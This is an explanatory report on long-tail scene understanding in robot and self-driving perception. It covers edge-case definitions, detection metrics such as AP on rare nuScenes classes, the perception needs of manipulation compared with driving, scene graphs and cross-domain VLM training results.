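# Long-tail scene understanding in learned perception for robots and self-driving cars

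## What is scene understanding, and what is the long tail?

Self-driving cars and many newer robots rely on learned perception, which is software that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. It turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, or directly into an action. Its task is scene understanding, which means determining what is present, where it is, how it is moving, what state it is in and what it implies for the next action. Learned perception handles ordinary scenes well and unusual ones less well. Engineers call these unusual scenes the long tail. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are common enough to matter.

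Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes two scenes that contain the same objects (a person, a pole and a stop sign) but imply different next actions for a self-driving car. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds up a pole with a stop sign at the top. The car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow".

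The scenes differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground or held by a person. Other clues help a little. The worker is probably wearing high-visibility clothing, and roadworks may be visible unless they are around a corner. A detailed map would show where the permanent signs are, though Koopman warns that maps contain errors and that some cars have no map for some places.

### One scene, two kinds of system

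Suppose a car running modular software is approaching the construction worker. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides such a system into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, with each stage passing its output to the next.

The car's cameras record colour, edges and lettering, so they pick up the red octagon and the word on it, but distance is hard to judge from an image. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. It places the worker accurately, but the points are sparse and reveal little about what the object is. Radar reaches further and measures speed directly, but it produces even fewer returns. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, gives typical ranges of 50 to 150 metres for lidar and 200 to 300 metres for radar. Equipment has since improved.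 The robotaxi company Waymo (2024) described a set of 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars that covers up to 500 metres, and Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with that generation of hardware in February 2026.

The perception stage turns these signals into objects. A detector gives each object it finds a class label from a fixed list and a 3D bounding box that records its position, size and heading. Other formats include segmentation, which labels every pixel or lidar point, and occupancy maps, which record which parts of space are filled, even by objects whose class is not on the list. A tracker links detections over time, the prediction stage estimates where the tracked objects will be in a few seconds, and the planner picks a path for the controls to follow.

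For our worker, the detector might correctly report a pedestrian and a stop sign. But as Kapse points out, a detector typically passes on only the box and the label and leaves out the rest of the scene. Here, that includes the worker's hand around the pole. The planner receives only a stationary pedestrian and a stop sign, so it applies the usual rule, and the car stops, waits and then drives into the roadworks while the sign still reads "stop".

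A given company's cars may not behave this way, because engineers can add a class for hand-held signs. They then have to handle school buses, whose stop signs apply only when extended. Koopman also asks about a student wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. Carscoops reports that an Arizona content creator wore such a shirt and filmed Waymo cars stopping for it several times, which is a safer mistake than failing to stop for a real sign. He suspects that the cars classified him as a construction worker, but the video is not enough to tell whether he is right.

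An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single trained model from sensor data to action. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units that produced a steering direction from a 30 by 32 unit camera image and a coarse laser range image. Today's models are much larger, but many still learn by imitation: training adjusts the model until its output matches what human drivers did in recorded drives. Because nobody has decided in advance that the hand on the pole is irrelevant, that information can still affect braking. But if the recordings contain few drivers waiting at hand-held signs, training does little to make the model tell the two scenes apart, and an engineer who inspects the model will struggle to find out whether it can. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this opacity among the main weaknesses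 of such models, along with fragility in rare scenarios.

The two designs have become more alike. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which can also be used for a system with separate modules. Waymo trains its own system this way, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical summaries. Another is a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text together and can describe a scene or answer questions about it. A decoder combines the outputs of both and proposes a path, which a separate layer checks. During training, errors in the decoder's output are passed back to adjust the other two components, so the summaries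 come to include information that helps the driving, even if no engineer thought of it.

Waymo illustrates what a vision-language model (VLM) adds with the example of a vehicle on fire. If the lane beside it is clear, a map of free space would let the car pass, but the VLM can signal the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo does not report how often that signal is right. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive alone. Other developers extend the VLM to output driving actions, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA).

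### Learning from examples, and keeping score

All these systems learn from examples. For a detector, an example is a sensor recording together with the correct boxes. For a model that learns by imitation, it is a recording together with the path the driver took. A loss function puts a number on the gap between the model's output and the right answer, and training adjusts the model to make the average of that number over all N examples as small as possible:

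average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_N) / N

Every example has the same weight in the average loss, so a kind of scene counts in proportion to how often it appears. If one example in 10,000 shows a hand-held stop sign and each wrong answer has a loss of 1, getting every hand-held sign wrong adds only 0.0001 to the average, and a tiny improvement on parked cars would offset it. Imbalance on this scale occurs in real datasets such as nuScenes, where the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common.

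The training distribution is the mix of situations that the training examples come from, including how often each situation occurs. An input unlike that mix is out-of-distribution, and good average results on the training distribution are weak evidence that a system will handle it. Koopman's example is a rainy day for a car trained only on sunny days. Companies limit the problem by restricting each system to an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to operate.

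The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall. Suppose the test recordings contain 20 pedestrians, and a detector reports 16, of which 12 are really there. Its precision is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and its recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and an engineer can lower the threshold for reporting a box. If it then reports 25 pedestrians, 16 of them real, recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 64%. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, on a scale from 0 to 100, and mAP is the mean AP over classes.

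Benchmarks set conventions for which objects count as "really there" and which detections count as correct. In nuScenes, a detection is correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, measured on the ground plane, and the score is averaged over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still follows this protocol, and notes that the protocol excludes any object that returned no lidar or radar signal.

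Averaging over classes protects rare classes to some extent, because each of the ten classes nuScenes scores counts for a tenth of the total, however few objects it contains. Within a class, though, rare cases barely affect the score. A detector that misses all 20 people in yellow raincoats among 10,000 pedestrians loses 0.2 percentage points of recall. Koopman's team found that an early perception system did have trouble detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises the broader concern that detection scores may be only weakly related to planning. In Koopman's stop sign example, a detector could score 100 on both scenes without giving the planner any way to tell them apart.

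### What is in the tail

Koopman compares the long tail to a lottery. Someone who records the results of a million Powerball tickets will probably see no grand prize, even though it is the result that matters most. Severe crashes are also rare per mile driven but matter most.

In *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of difficult scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for categories such as construction zones, cut-ins and debris on the road. The search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept some 30% of those. That leaves 0.03% of the total, or roughly 300 miles of long-tail scenes in every million miles of driving. Another team could easily get a different figure, because it depends on the search criteria and on what the reviewers count as a long-tail scene.

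Koopman has argued since at least *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that rare scenes are hard to manage, even if they are few in total, because they are of many kinds and each kind seldom recurs. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of surprise and each occurs once in ten million miles. A fleet would then meet a surprise every 1,000 miles on average. If engineers find and fix a hundred kinds, the interval grows only to about 1,010 miles. Koopman concludes that training will not catch up in the foreseeable future and that robotaxis will continue to need remote assistance from humans, which itself works only under certain conditions.

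The surprises include rare objects, rare conditions and rare events. A rare object might be an elephant on an American city street, or the sign Koopman has seen at naval air stations that tells drivers to stop for crossing jet fighters. It can also be a familiar object with an unfamiliar attribute. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who is standing still while travelling at 20 miles an hour, as a person on an electric scooter does. Rare conditions, such as fog or a flooded road, change the whole input at once. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) bases its classification on whether something new appears in one part of the image or the whole image changes. Rare events, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway, unfold over time. Schmidt and colleagues largely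 leave these out because their method examines one image at a time.

New combinations of familiar things are the hardest to list, because even a hundred things make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Koopman once slowed down for a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road because something looked odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see, and a car driving between them would have caught the leash. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ball rolling into the street, from which a driver infers that a child may follow. They argue that the bottleneck is shifting from perception to this kind of reasoning, though they acknowledge that perception remains unsolved.

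Koopman also sorts unfamiliar inputs by where they lie relative to the training data. Suppose the training examples form two clusters, one for dry roads and one for wet roads. A road that is still damp after the rain has stopped falls between the clusters, and the model may treat it as fully dry or fully wet, with nothing to make it choose well. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the model has no basis for a response. Engineers usually address both cases by collecting more data. This works less well for Koopman's third case, a dry road that is slippery because of spilled oil or sand. Such roads belong to the distribution that engineers meant to sample, but they are so rare that the sample missed them.

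The stop signs don't fit the chart well, because person, pole and sign all sit in the middle of dense clusters. The two scenes may have nearly the same position unless one of the axes records who or what is holding the pole. Distance from the training data would not help detect the unusual scene.

### Two meanings of "edge case"

Engineers use "edge case" for much of this, but they disagree about what it means. Some define it by rarity in the world. BSI, the standards body, defines it in its vocabulary entry *Edge case* (2022) as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario", such as exceptionally low visibility, and reserves "corner case" for combinations of such values. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) widens the definition to situations that are novel or rare, so electric scooters counted when they first appeared.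 Koopman also used to define the term by rarity. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) began its definition with "a rare situation".

Koopman now defines edge cases as things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it, regardless of whether people consider them rare. High-visibility vests are common, but they are an edge case for a car whose training avoided construction zones. Kangaroos were an edge case for a test car in Australia whose software was designed on the assumption that an animal's feet are on the ground. Schmidt and colleagues propose a similar definition based on probability, in which a new input is a corner case if its density under the training data is close to zero. They point out that an earlier classification listed traffic jams as an anomaly, even though BMW and Daimler had systems on the road that worked only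 in traffic jams.

An advantage of the older meaning is that a regulator or test engineer can list rare situations and apply the same list to every car, whereas outsiders seldom see a company's training data. Koopman also claims that any mistake made without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case, which is hard to accept as it stands. If that were true, calling a failure an edge case could never explain it, because the label would only restate that a failure occurred. Koopman expects objections but holds to the claim.

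In this report, an edge case is a situation that is under-represented in, or missing from, a system's training data, however common it is in the world. Whether an edge case caused a given failure has to be established with evidence. "Long tail" refers to situations that are rare in the world. The two need separate names because a model learns from the frequencies in its training data, which may be very different from those on the street. The difference is even clearer with household robots, which need to understand different things about a scene than cars do. For example, a mug that its owner uses every morning is an edge case for the robot if the training data contained nothing like it.

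## What must a robot understand about a scene that a car need not, and the reverse?

A self-driving car can treat a mug in the road as a small obstacle, so it needs to know only roughly where the mug is and whether it is safe to drive over. A robot making tea needs to know where the mug's handle is, whether the mug is clean, whether another mug is stacked inside it and how hard a gripper can squeeze it. But the robot can take a minute over the job, and it doesn't need to understand traffic lights.

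Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, trace much of the difference to contact. Navigation mainly controls a machine's own motion, while manipulation deliberately uses contact to change the state of other objects. Driving is a form of navigation, and the table compares its requirements with those of manipulation. Some of the differences come from contact, and others from speed or from roads being public.

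| Requirement | Self-driving car | Object-handling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Up to several hundred metres, all around | Mostly arm's reach, plus the layout of a room or building |
| Speed and reaction time | Fractions of a second | Often seconds, though a slipping glass or hot food cannot wait |
| Positional tolerance | Tens of centimetres in open traffic, centimetres beside people | About a centimetre or less where the gripper meets the object |
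| Kinds of object | A few broad classes, with endless odd exceptions | Thousands, including near-identical items with different uses |
| Object state | Signal colours, brake lights, opening doors | Open, full, hot, dirty, locked, plugged in |
| Parts and affordances | Few, such as a door that may swing out | Handles, lids, knobs and buttons that this robot can use |
| Weight and softness | Occasionally, for debris | Almost every grasp |
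| Hidden and stacked objects | Anticipate a person behind a parked van | Find the item, uncover it and unstack it in a safe order |
| Memory of places | Maps that a whole fleet can share | Where one household keeps its things, which move daily |
| Rules | Traffic law, signs, right of way | No common code, only the household's preferences |
| Other people's intentions | Predict what strangers will do next | Work out what the owner wants, and keep clear of people and pets |

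### A hundred metres and ten centimetres

The range and reaction time that a car needs follow from its stopping distance. Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* reproduces the typical figures from the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Britain. At 70 mph, the motorway speed limit, a car covers 21 metres while the driver thinks and 75 metres while it brakes, or 96 metres in all. The general formula is:

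stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. At 70 mph, v is 31.3 metres per second, so the Code's figures imply that t is 0.67 seconds and a is about 6.5 metres per second squared.

Few people react that fast. *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, from the road safety charity Brake, gives an average thinking time of 1.5 seconds, which adds 25 metres to the stopping distance at 70 mph. The average is based on a literature review that Brake requested from the Transport Research Laboratory.

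For a self-driving car, t is the time the system takes to sense, recognise and decide, and the car travels 3.1 metres in each tenth of a second. Recognising the obstacle from far enough away matters even more. If the car first recognises a stationary obstacle at 50 metres, the lower end of the typical lidar range that nuScenes gives, reacts as fast as the Code's driver, and brakes without steering, it hits the obstacle at about 55 mph. If it recognised the obstacle at 500 metres, the range of Waymo's newer sensors, it would have 16 seconds before reaching it.

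A sensor may detect an object long before the software can identify it. At 100 metres, an adult takes up only about one degree of the view, and an error of one degree in direction would shift the person's estimated position sideways by 1.7 metres, or about half a lane. The car also has to assess the road surface, because braking distance doubles to 150 metres if a wet surface halves the deceleration.

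A robot that handles objects must know precisely where they are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Suppose a robot 50 cm wide goes through a doorway 80 cm wide. It has 15 cm to spare on each side, so an error of 10 cm still leaves 5 cm. If the same robot reaches for a glass 7 cm wide with a gripper that opens to 8.5 cm, it has only 0.75 cm to spare on each side. With a sideways error of 10 cm, the gripper misses the glass. An error of 4 cm is worse, because one finger hits the glass and may knock it over.

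Epoch AI adds that navigation involves no contact forces and that skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to navigation than to handling objects. It says this is why robots that move around are in commercial use while most robots that handle objects remain in the laboratory.

The argument applies better to a delivery robot than to a car. A car's tyres are always in contact with the road, and their grip determines how quickly it can slow down. Small position errors also matter to a car at close range. Waymo uses short-range lidars because it needs centimetre-scale accuracy around pedestrians, cyclists and opening car doors. Most importantly, the 10 cm comparison covers only position errors. In Koopman's stop sign example, a car could locate the construction worker to the centimetre and still drive into the roadworks.

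The difference in speed also affects which models each machine can use. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) sent images to commercial VLMs over the internet and waited three to ten seconds for each answer. A car at 70 mph travels 94 to 313 metres in that time, though a model on board would answer faster. In a home, a few seconds often make little difference. Epoch AI estimates that robots typically work three to ten times slower than people, and argues that this is tolerable if the owner is out. Cooking is an exception, because a delay can overcook pasta and the robot cannot reverse that.

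### Contact, rules and other people

A car mostly has to avoid touching things, so it can often act safely without knowing what they are. If an occupancy map shows that something fills the space ahead, the car can slow down or steer around it. This can make the car brake unnecessarily, such as for an empty plastic bag, but it also works for many objects that no engineer thought to list. A robot can't simply avoid every object, because it has to touch things to pick them up.

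A robot that handles objects must account for properties that a camera barely records, such as weight. A full milk carton and an empty one can look the same. Hereid (2022), in *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build*, points out that household objects may be fragile, soft, heavy or irregular, and that contact is hard to model and even harder to control. A few minutes of cooking can involve a pan, a spatula, a stove knob, a refrigerator handle, an egg and a bottle of oil, each of which needs a different grip. Hereid also notes that most grippers lack the sense of force that human hands have. Hardware has improved since 2022, but household robots still have to grasp the same range of objects.

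A robot can also learn about a scene by touching it. It can lift a carton to feel its weight, pull a drawer to see if it is locked, or move a box to look behind it. A car can edge forward to see around a parked van, but it cannot use contact to find out whether a pedestrian means to cross. It has to predict what a stranger will do, usually within a second or so.

A self-driving car must understand traffic conventions that a kitchen robot can ignore. A red light has the same meaning on every street in a city, and lane markings, right of way and indicators also make other road users more predictable. Some signals are audible, and Waymo's cars carry microphones to detect sirens and railway crossings. Waymo reports that its cars can often detect which way a siren is moving before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

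Homes have no equivalent of the traffic code. One family keeps its mugs above the kettle and another keeps them in a drawer, with no sign to show where they are. A robot has to learn these habits from the people who live there and interpret what they ask for. Someone who asks it to fill the bathtub does not mention the tap or the plug. The robot still has to predict how people and pets close by will move, but they usually move at walking pace.

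For a similar reason, a car can reuse more of what it remembers about a place than a robot can. When one car in a fleet finds a closed lane, the company can alert the others, and the lane will probably still be closed an hour later. A robot's knowledge of one kitchen is of little use in the next, and it goes out of date when someone empties the dishwasher. Epoch AI observes that a factory can arrange its space to suit its robots and keep it that way, whereas people don't want to retrain a home robot after buying new pans. Even in a familiar kitchen, objects can be in unexpected states, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full or a plate with dried food on it instead of fresh.

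### What an object allows a robot to do

In robotics, an affordance is an action that an object or surface allows a particular robot to take. A handle affords grasping if the robot has a suitable gripper, and a shelf affords placing if the robot can reach it. The idea comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who applied it to animals in their environments.

Song and colleagues describe several ways to predict affordances. Geometric methods use an object's 3D shape and joints, for instance to predict which way a door swings. Visual methods mark the pixels of an image where an action is likely to work. Semantic methods rely on the names of parts, so a robot can apply what it has learned about one lid to another. Multimodal methods combine such cues with language. Each prediction is only a candidate, because a good place to grasp may be out of reach or behind something else.

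Jones and colleagues tested whether VLMs take account of the robot's body. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 images of 100 everyday objects and short descriptions of six non-humanoid robots. Each robot was a cylinder 30 cm wide and 50 cm high with one ability: to scoop, push, pick, lift, cut or collect. They scored the models' answers against human labels of what each robot could do with the objects, using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

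The best model, Gemini, averaged 0.5 across the six robots. Most errors were failures to list something that the robot could do, but the models also listed things that it couldn't. The lifting robot could raise only objects that it could get underneath, yet GPT-5 and Claude listed objects on the ground. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, yet the models listed a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. The golf ball is arguable, since it usually has a plastic cover. Scores were higher for food and sports equipment than for construction items, which Jones and colleagues attribute to training images that mostly show people handling familiar things.

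The same study's results for a humanoid robot are harder to interpret because the labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting. The models often suggested other sensible actions, such as throwing a tennis ball, and scored lower when they omitted the labelled ones. Newer models may do better, but they will still need a description of the robot, because an image of a heavy box cannot show whether the robot is strong enough to lift it.

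### Boxes for cars, graphs for robots

Because their needs differ, engineers give cars and robots different descriptions of a scene. A car has to keep clear of things, so its description uses boxes and occupancy maps to mark the space to avoid, and predicted paths to represent other people's intentions. Lanes represent many of the road's rules as lines that a planner can follow.

A robot can use a box around a refrigerator to avoid walking into it, but the box does not help the robot open the door. For tasks like this, many researchers use a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and whose edges are the relations between them. In *MomaGraph*, Ju, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier graphs usually recorded either where objects are or how they affect each other, and that a household robot needs both. Their graphs also include parts such as handles and knobs, and leave out objects irrelevant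 to the task.

MomaGraph has nine spatial relations, such as "left of", "higher than" and "touching", and six functional ones: opening or closing, adjusting, controlling, activating, powering and pairing. An edge points from the object that causes a change to the object that changes, for example from a switch to a lamp.

One of the paper's examples is a stove with several knobs, only one of which controls the burner that the robot needs. The process runs as follows:

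1. The robot photographs the stove from several angles, and a VLM called MomaGraph-R1 receives the images and the instruction.
2. The model creates nodes for the burner and the knobs. It leaves out the toaster.
3. It adds the spatial relations. Since the knobs look alike, it also draws a tentative "control" edge from each of them to the burner.
4. The robot turns one knob and watches the burner.
5. If nothing happens, the system deletes that knob's edge. If the burner lights, it confirms the edge and deletes the others.

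The paper defines the new graph as a function of the old graph, the action and the state the robot observes afterwards. This function doesn't determine which knob to try first, or whether trying knobs is wise. On a real stove, the wrong knob might heat a plastic bowl that someone left on another burner. Ju and colleagues put the choice of action outside the scope of their work. The household tasks they ran on a real robot involved a cabinet, a microwave, a television and lights.

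MomaGraph-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward rises when the model names the right type of action and when its graph has the right nodes and edges. The node reward is the number of objects that appear in both the model's graph and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct graph contains a burner and a knob, and the model lists a burner, a knob and a kettle, the node reward is 2/3.

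The model did best when its graphs held both spatial and functional relations. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about household tasks, it scored 71.6% with both, 64.9% with only functional relations and 59.9% with only spatial ones. Asking general models to write a graph before planning also helped. GPT-5's score rose from 66.5% to 71.6%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 69.8% to 73.9%. The benchmark may favour this approach, however, because Ju and colleagues had a VLM write the questions from the scene graphs as well as the images. They then checked the questions by hand.

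Stacked objects show why a robot must keep its graph up to date. In *RoBoSR*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a robot put cups in a basket and plates on a shelf. A blue cup stood on a blue plate, so the plate could not be moved yet. The robot shelved the plate only after it had put the cup in the basket and the graph had changed to show the cup there. It then did the same with the next cup and plate. If someone moves an object or the robot drops one, the new graph no longer matches the expected one, and the system can plan again.

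In RoBoSR, one model outlines the objects in the image, and a set of rules then determines their states and relations to build a graph. A language model chooses the next action from the graph and the instruction without seeing the image, so it cannot use anything the graph leaves out. The graph records whether an object is open or closed, but unless engineers add temperature, the language model cannot distinguish a hot pan from a cold one.

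Hu and colleagues acknowledge related limits. Their graphs cannot represent a half-open door precisely or describe the shape of a crumpled towel, and the planner depends on the perception stage getting the graph right. Training on deliberately corrupted graphs made the planner more robust to wrong or missing information, but it performed slightly worse on clean graphs, and this training cannot supply information that the graph format cannot represent.

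### Road miles and robot hours

Cars also have far more data to learn from. By February 2026, Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and was adding millions each week. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is about 10 million hours. If long-tail scenes make up 0.03% of driving, as in the logs that Xu and colleagues searched, they account for about 60,000 of those miles.

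Epoch AI reports far smaller figures for robots. The company Physical Intelligence used data from around 104 homes to train a model that tidies bedrooms. For most of a set of difficult chores, such as using a key, it collected less than nine hours of task-specific data. The robot and car figures are not directly comparable, because those nine hours came on top of broad pretraining and a car company does not train on every mile. Even so, the gap is so large that adjusting for these differences would probably not close it.

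Many robots are already in use, but what they lack most is varied experience. Amazon alone has deployed more than a million robotic units, according to Epoch AI, but most have limited autonomy and all of them work in its own facilities. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but folding towels teaches a robot little about handling mugs.

Data is also harder to pool across robots than across cars. Waymo installs the same driving system in different vehicles and adjusts the sensors, so most of what the system learns in one car applies to the next. Two robots may have different arms, grippers and cameras, and a movement that works for one can be impossible for the other. Hu and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each basic skill, such as grasping a mug by its handle. Simulation could supply some of the missing data, but it is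 less reliable for contact, where robots need it most.

### One model for both

If cars and robots share some of what they need to understand, then data from one might help the other. Xiaomi's Embodied Intelligence Team tested this with *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), a VLM with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about both driving and household scenes. The team started from an existing VLM and trained it in four stages:

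1. General images and text, together with robot data on affordances, task planning and spatial relations.
2. The same data plus driving data, which covers perception, prediction of other road users and choice of manoeuvre.
3. The earlier data plus examples with written step-by-step reasoning.
4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, including correctly placed points and boxes.

The team also ran an ablation study, removing parts of the method to see what each contributes. The table gives average benchmark scores, where higher is better.

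| Training | Affordance | Spatial | Task planning | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.7 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 32.7 |
| Robot data only | 58.9 | 61.0 | 44.6 | 32.3 |
| Driving data only | 26.3 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 55.2 |
| All four stages | 65.6 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 63.4 |

The team concludes that the two domains reinforce each other, but the table only partly supports this. They describe the model trained only on robot data as strong in both domains, yet its driving score is slightly below the starting model's. Training only on driving data made the model much worse at affordances, presumably through forgetting some of its earlier learning about objects such as handles and lids. Training on both kinds of data improved results on the robot tasks, especially planning, but lowered the driving score by 2.2 points.

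The best evidence that robot and driving data help each other is the last row of the ablation, where the driving score rises to 63.4. But that model was also trained with reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, and the others were not. The ablation doesn't include a model that went through the same later stages with driving data alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the robot data.

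The CODA-LM benchmark tests models on driving corner cases by asking them to describe unusual objects, explain how they affect the car and suggest what to do. *MiMo-Embodied* scored 58.55, compared with 31.02 for the model it started from, 53.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58.10 for RoboTron-Drive, a specialised driving model. Its training data included CODA-LM data, so the score shows that it learned to answer this kind of question well, but is weaker evidence of how it handles corner cases unlike any in the dataset.

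The robot results are similarly mixed. The model scored 61.76 on RoboSpatial, which tests spatial relations for robots, against 50.05 for the starting model and 59.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RefSpatial, where it must locate the object or free space that a phrase describes, it scored 48.00 against Gemini's 38.16, again after training on related data. In the paper's tables, the model comes first on ten of the 17 robot benchmarks, including four of the nine spatial ones, although the abstract reports new records on all 17.

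These scores show that a fairly small model can hold both kinds of knowledge without one displacing the other, if the training is arranged carefully. That could be useful to companies such as Xiaomi that make both cars and robots. The scores don't show whether training on kitchen scenes would make a car safer. Testing that would require a road comparison between cars trained with and without the robot data.

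The paper's driving tests do not go that far. In one, the model plans four seconds of driving from a single front-facing image, in a simulation where other road users do not react to the car. Another compares the model's planned path with a skilled human driver's, so a small early mistake never puts the car in a situation missing from the recordings. For robots, the paper shows pictures of successful examples but gives no failure rate. In one of them, the model marks a point on the handle of a pink spoon, and the rest of the robot must then move a gripper there.

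## How much worse is perception on rare objects in driving data?

By the usual metrics, perception is far worse on rare objects than on common ones. CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, reaches an average precision (AP) of 88.1 for cars and 0.1 for children on the nuScenes dataset. In *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Peri (2026) calls 3D detection nearly solved for a few common classes but still difficult for many rare ones, such as strollers and debris. The thesis includes two studies that measure this gap and try to narrow it.

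### Common, medium and rare classes

The makers of nuScenes labelled objects in 23 classes, but their standard benchmark scores only ten. In the first of the two studies, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, retrained existing detectors on 18 classes and scored all of them. The most common of the 18 has 1,670 times as many annotations as the rarest, a smaller ratio than for the whole dataset, which includes even rarer classes. The study sorts the 18 classes into three groups:

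- Many (over 50,000 examples per class): car, adult, truck, traffic cone and barrier.
- Medium (5,000 to 50,000): bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, construction vehicle, construction worker, and "pushable-pullable" objects such as shopping carts, luggage and bins.
- Few (under 5,000): child, police officer, stroller, emergency vehicle, debris, and personal mobility devices such as scooters.

The second study, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via 2D Late Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023), ran the same test on more detectors, including BEVFusion and CMT, which each combine camera and lidar data in a single network. The table gives the mean AP for each group.

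| Detector | Sensors | Many | Medium | Few | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 39.0 | 23.3 | 2.9 | 20.9 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| CMT | Both | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 | 44.4 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 75.5 | 52.0 | 12.8 | 45.5 |

CenterPoint scores about a twentieth as high on the rarest group as on the most common one. Even BEVFusion, the best of the four on rare classes, scores only a sixth as high on them as on common ones.

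### How merging classes hides the tail

The standard nuScenes benchmark leaves out some rare classes, such as strollers and debris. It merges others into larger classes, so adults, children, construction workers and police officers all count as "pedestrian". CenterPoint scores 87.7 on that merged class, even though it scores 0.1 on children.

Suppose the test recordings contain 1,000 pedestrians: 980 adults, 15 children and 5 police officers. A detector finds 90% of the adults but only 20% of the children and officers. Its recall for the merged class is:

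(980 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 88.6%

Overall recall would fall only to 88.2% if the detector missed every child and officer, and would rise only to 90.2% if it found them all. Averaging the recall for each of the three classes gives 43%, which makes the poor recall on the rare classes obvious.

However, a detector can have a very low AP for children even when it detects them. Suppose another detector correctly labels all 15 children but also labels 5% of the adults as children. That adds 49 incorrect "child" labels, so only 15 of the 64 are right, a precision of 23%. A small error rate on a common class can greatly lower the score for a class this rare.

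### Detected but mislabelled

To separate missed objects from mislabelled ones, Peri and colleagues used the tree of classes that comes with nuScenes. Each of the 18 classes belongs to one of three groups (vehicle, pedestrian or movable object), and all three groups belong to the root class, "object". Their hierarchical AP scores each class at three levels of strictness. For the class "child", the levels are:

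1. A "child" box counts as correct if it lies on a child and as a false alarm otherwise. This is ordinary AP.
2. The metric ignores "child" boxes that lie on adults or other members of the pedestrian group, so they no longer count as false alarms.
3. The metric also ignores "child" boxes on any other labelled object, such as a car.

If the score rises sharply from the first level to the second, the detector was confusing related classes. The table shows this for a version of CenterPoint that Peri and colleagues improved, partly by using a camera detector to remove doubtful lidar detections.

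| Class | Ordinary AP | Ignoring confusion within the group | Ignoring all confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 88.5 | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Construction worker | 35.8 | 52.0 | 56.3 |
| Stroller | 31.6 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| Child | 5.3 | 15.2 | 16.9 |

The score for children nearly triples at the second level and barely changes at the third, so the detector mostly confuses children with other pedestrians. Peri and colleagues also counted which classes it confused and found that it most often mistook a rare class for the dominant class in its group, such as an emergency vehicle for a car.

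Some of this apparent confusion may come from how they counted it. They matched a detection to any labelled object whose centre was within two metres, so a correct box around a parent could count as a mislabelled stroller. They suspect this happens with bicycles next to cars, and note that children and strollers are often close to adults.

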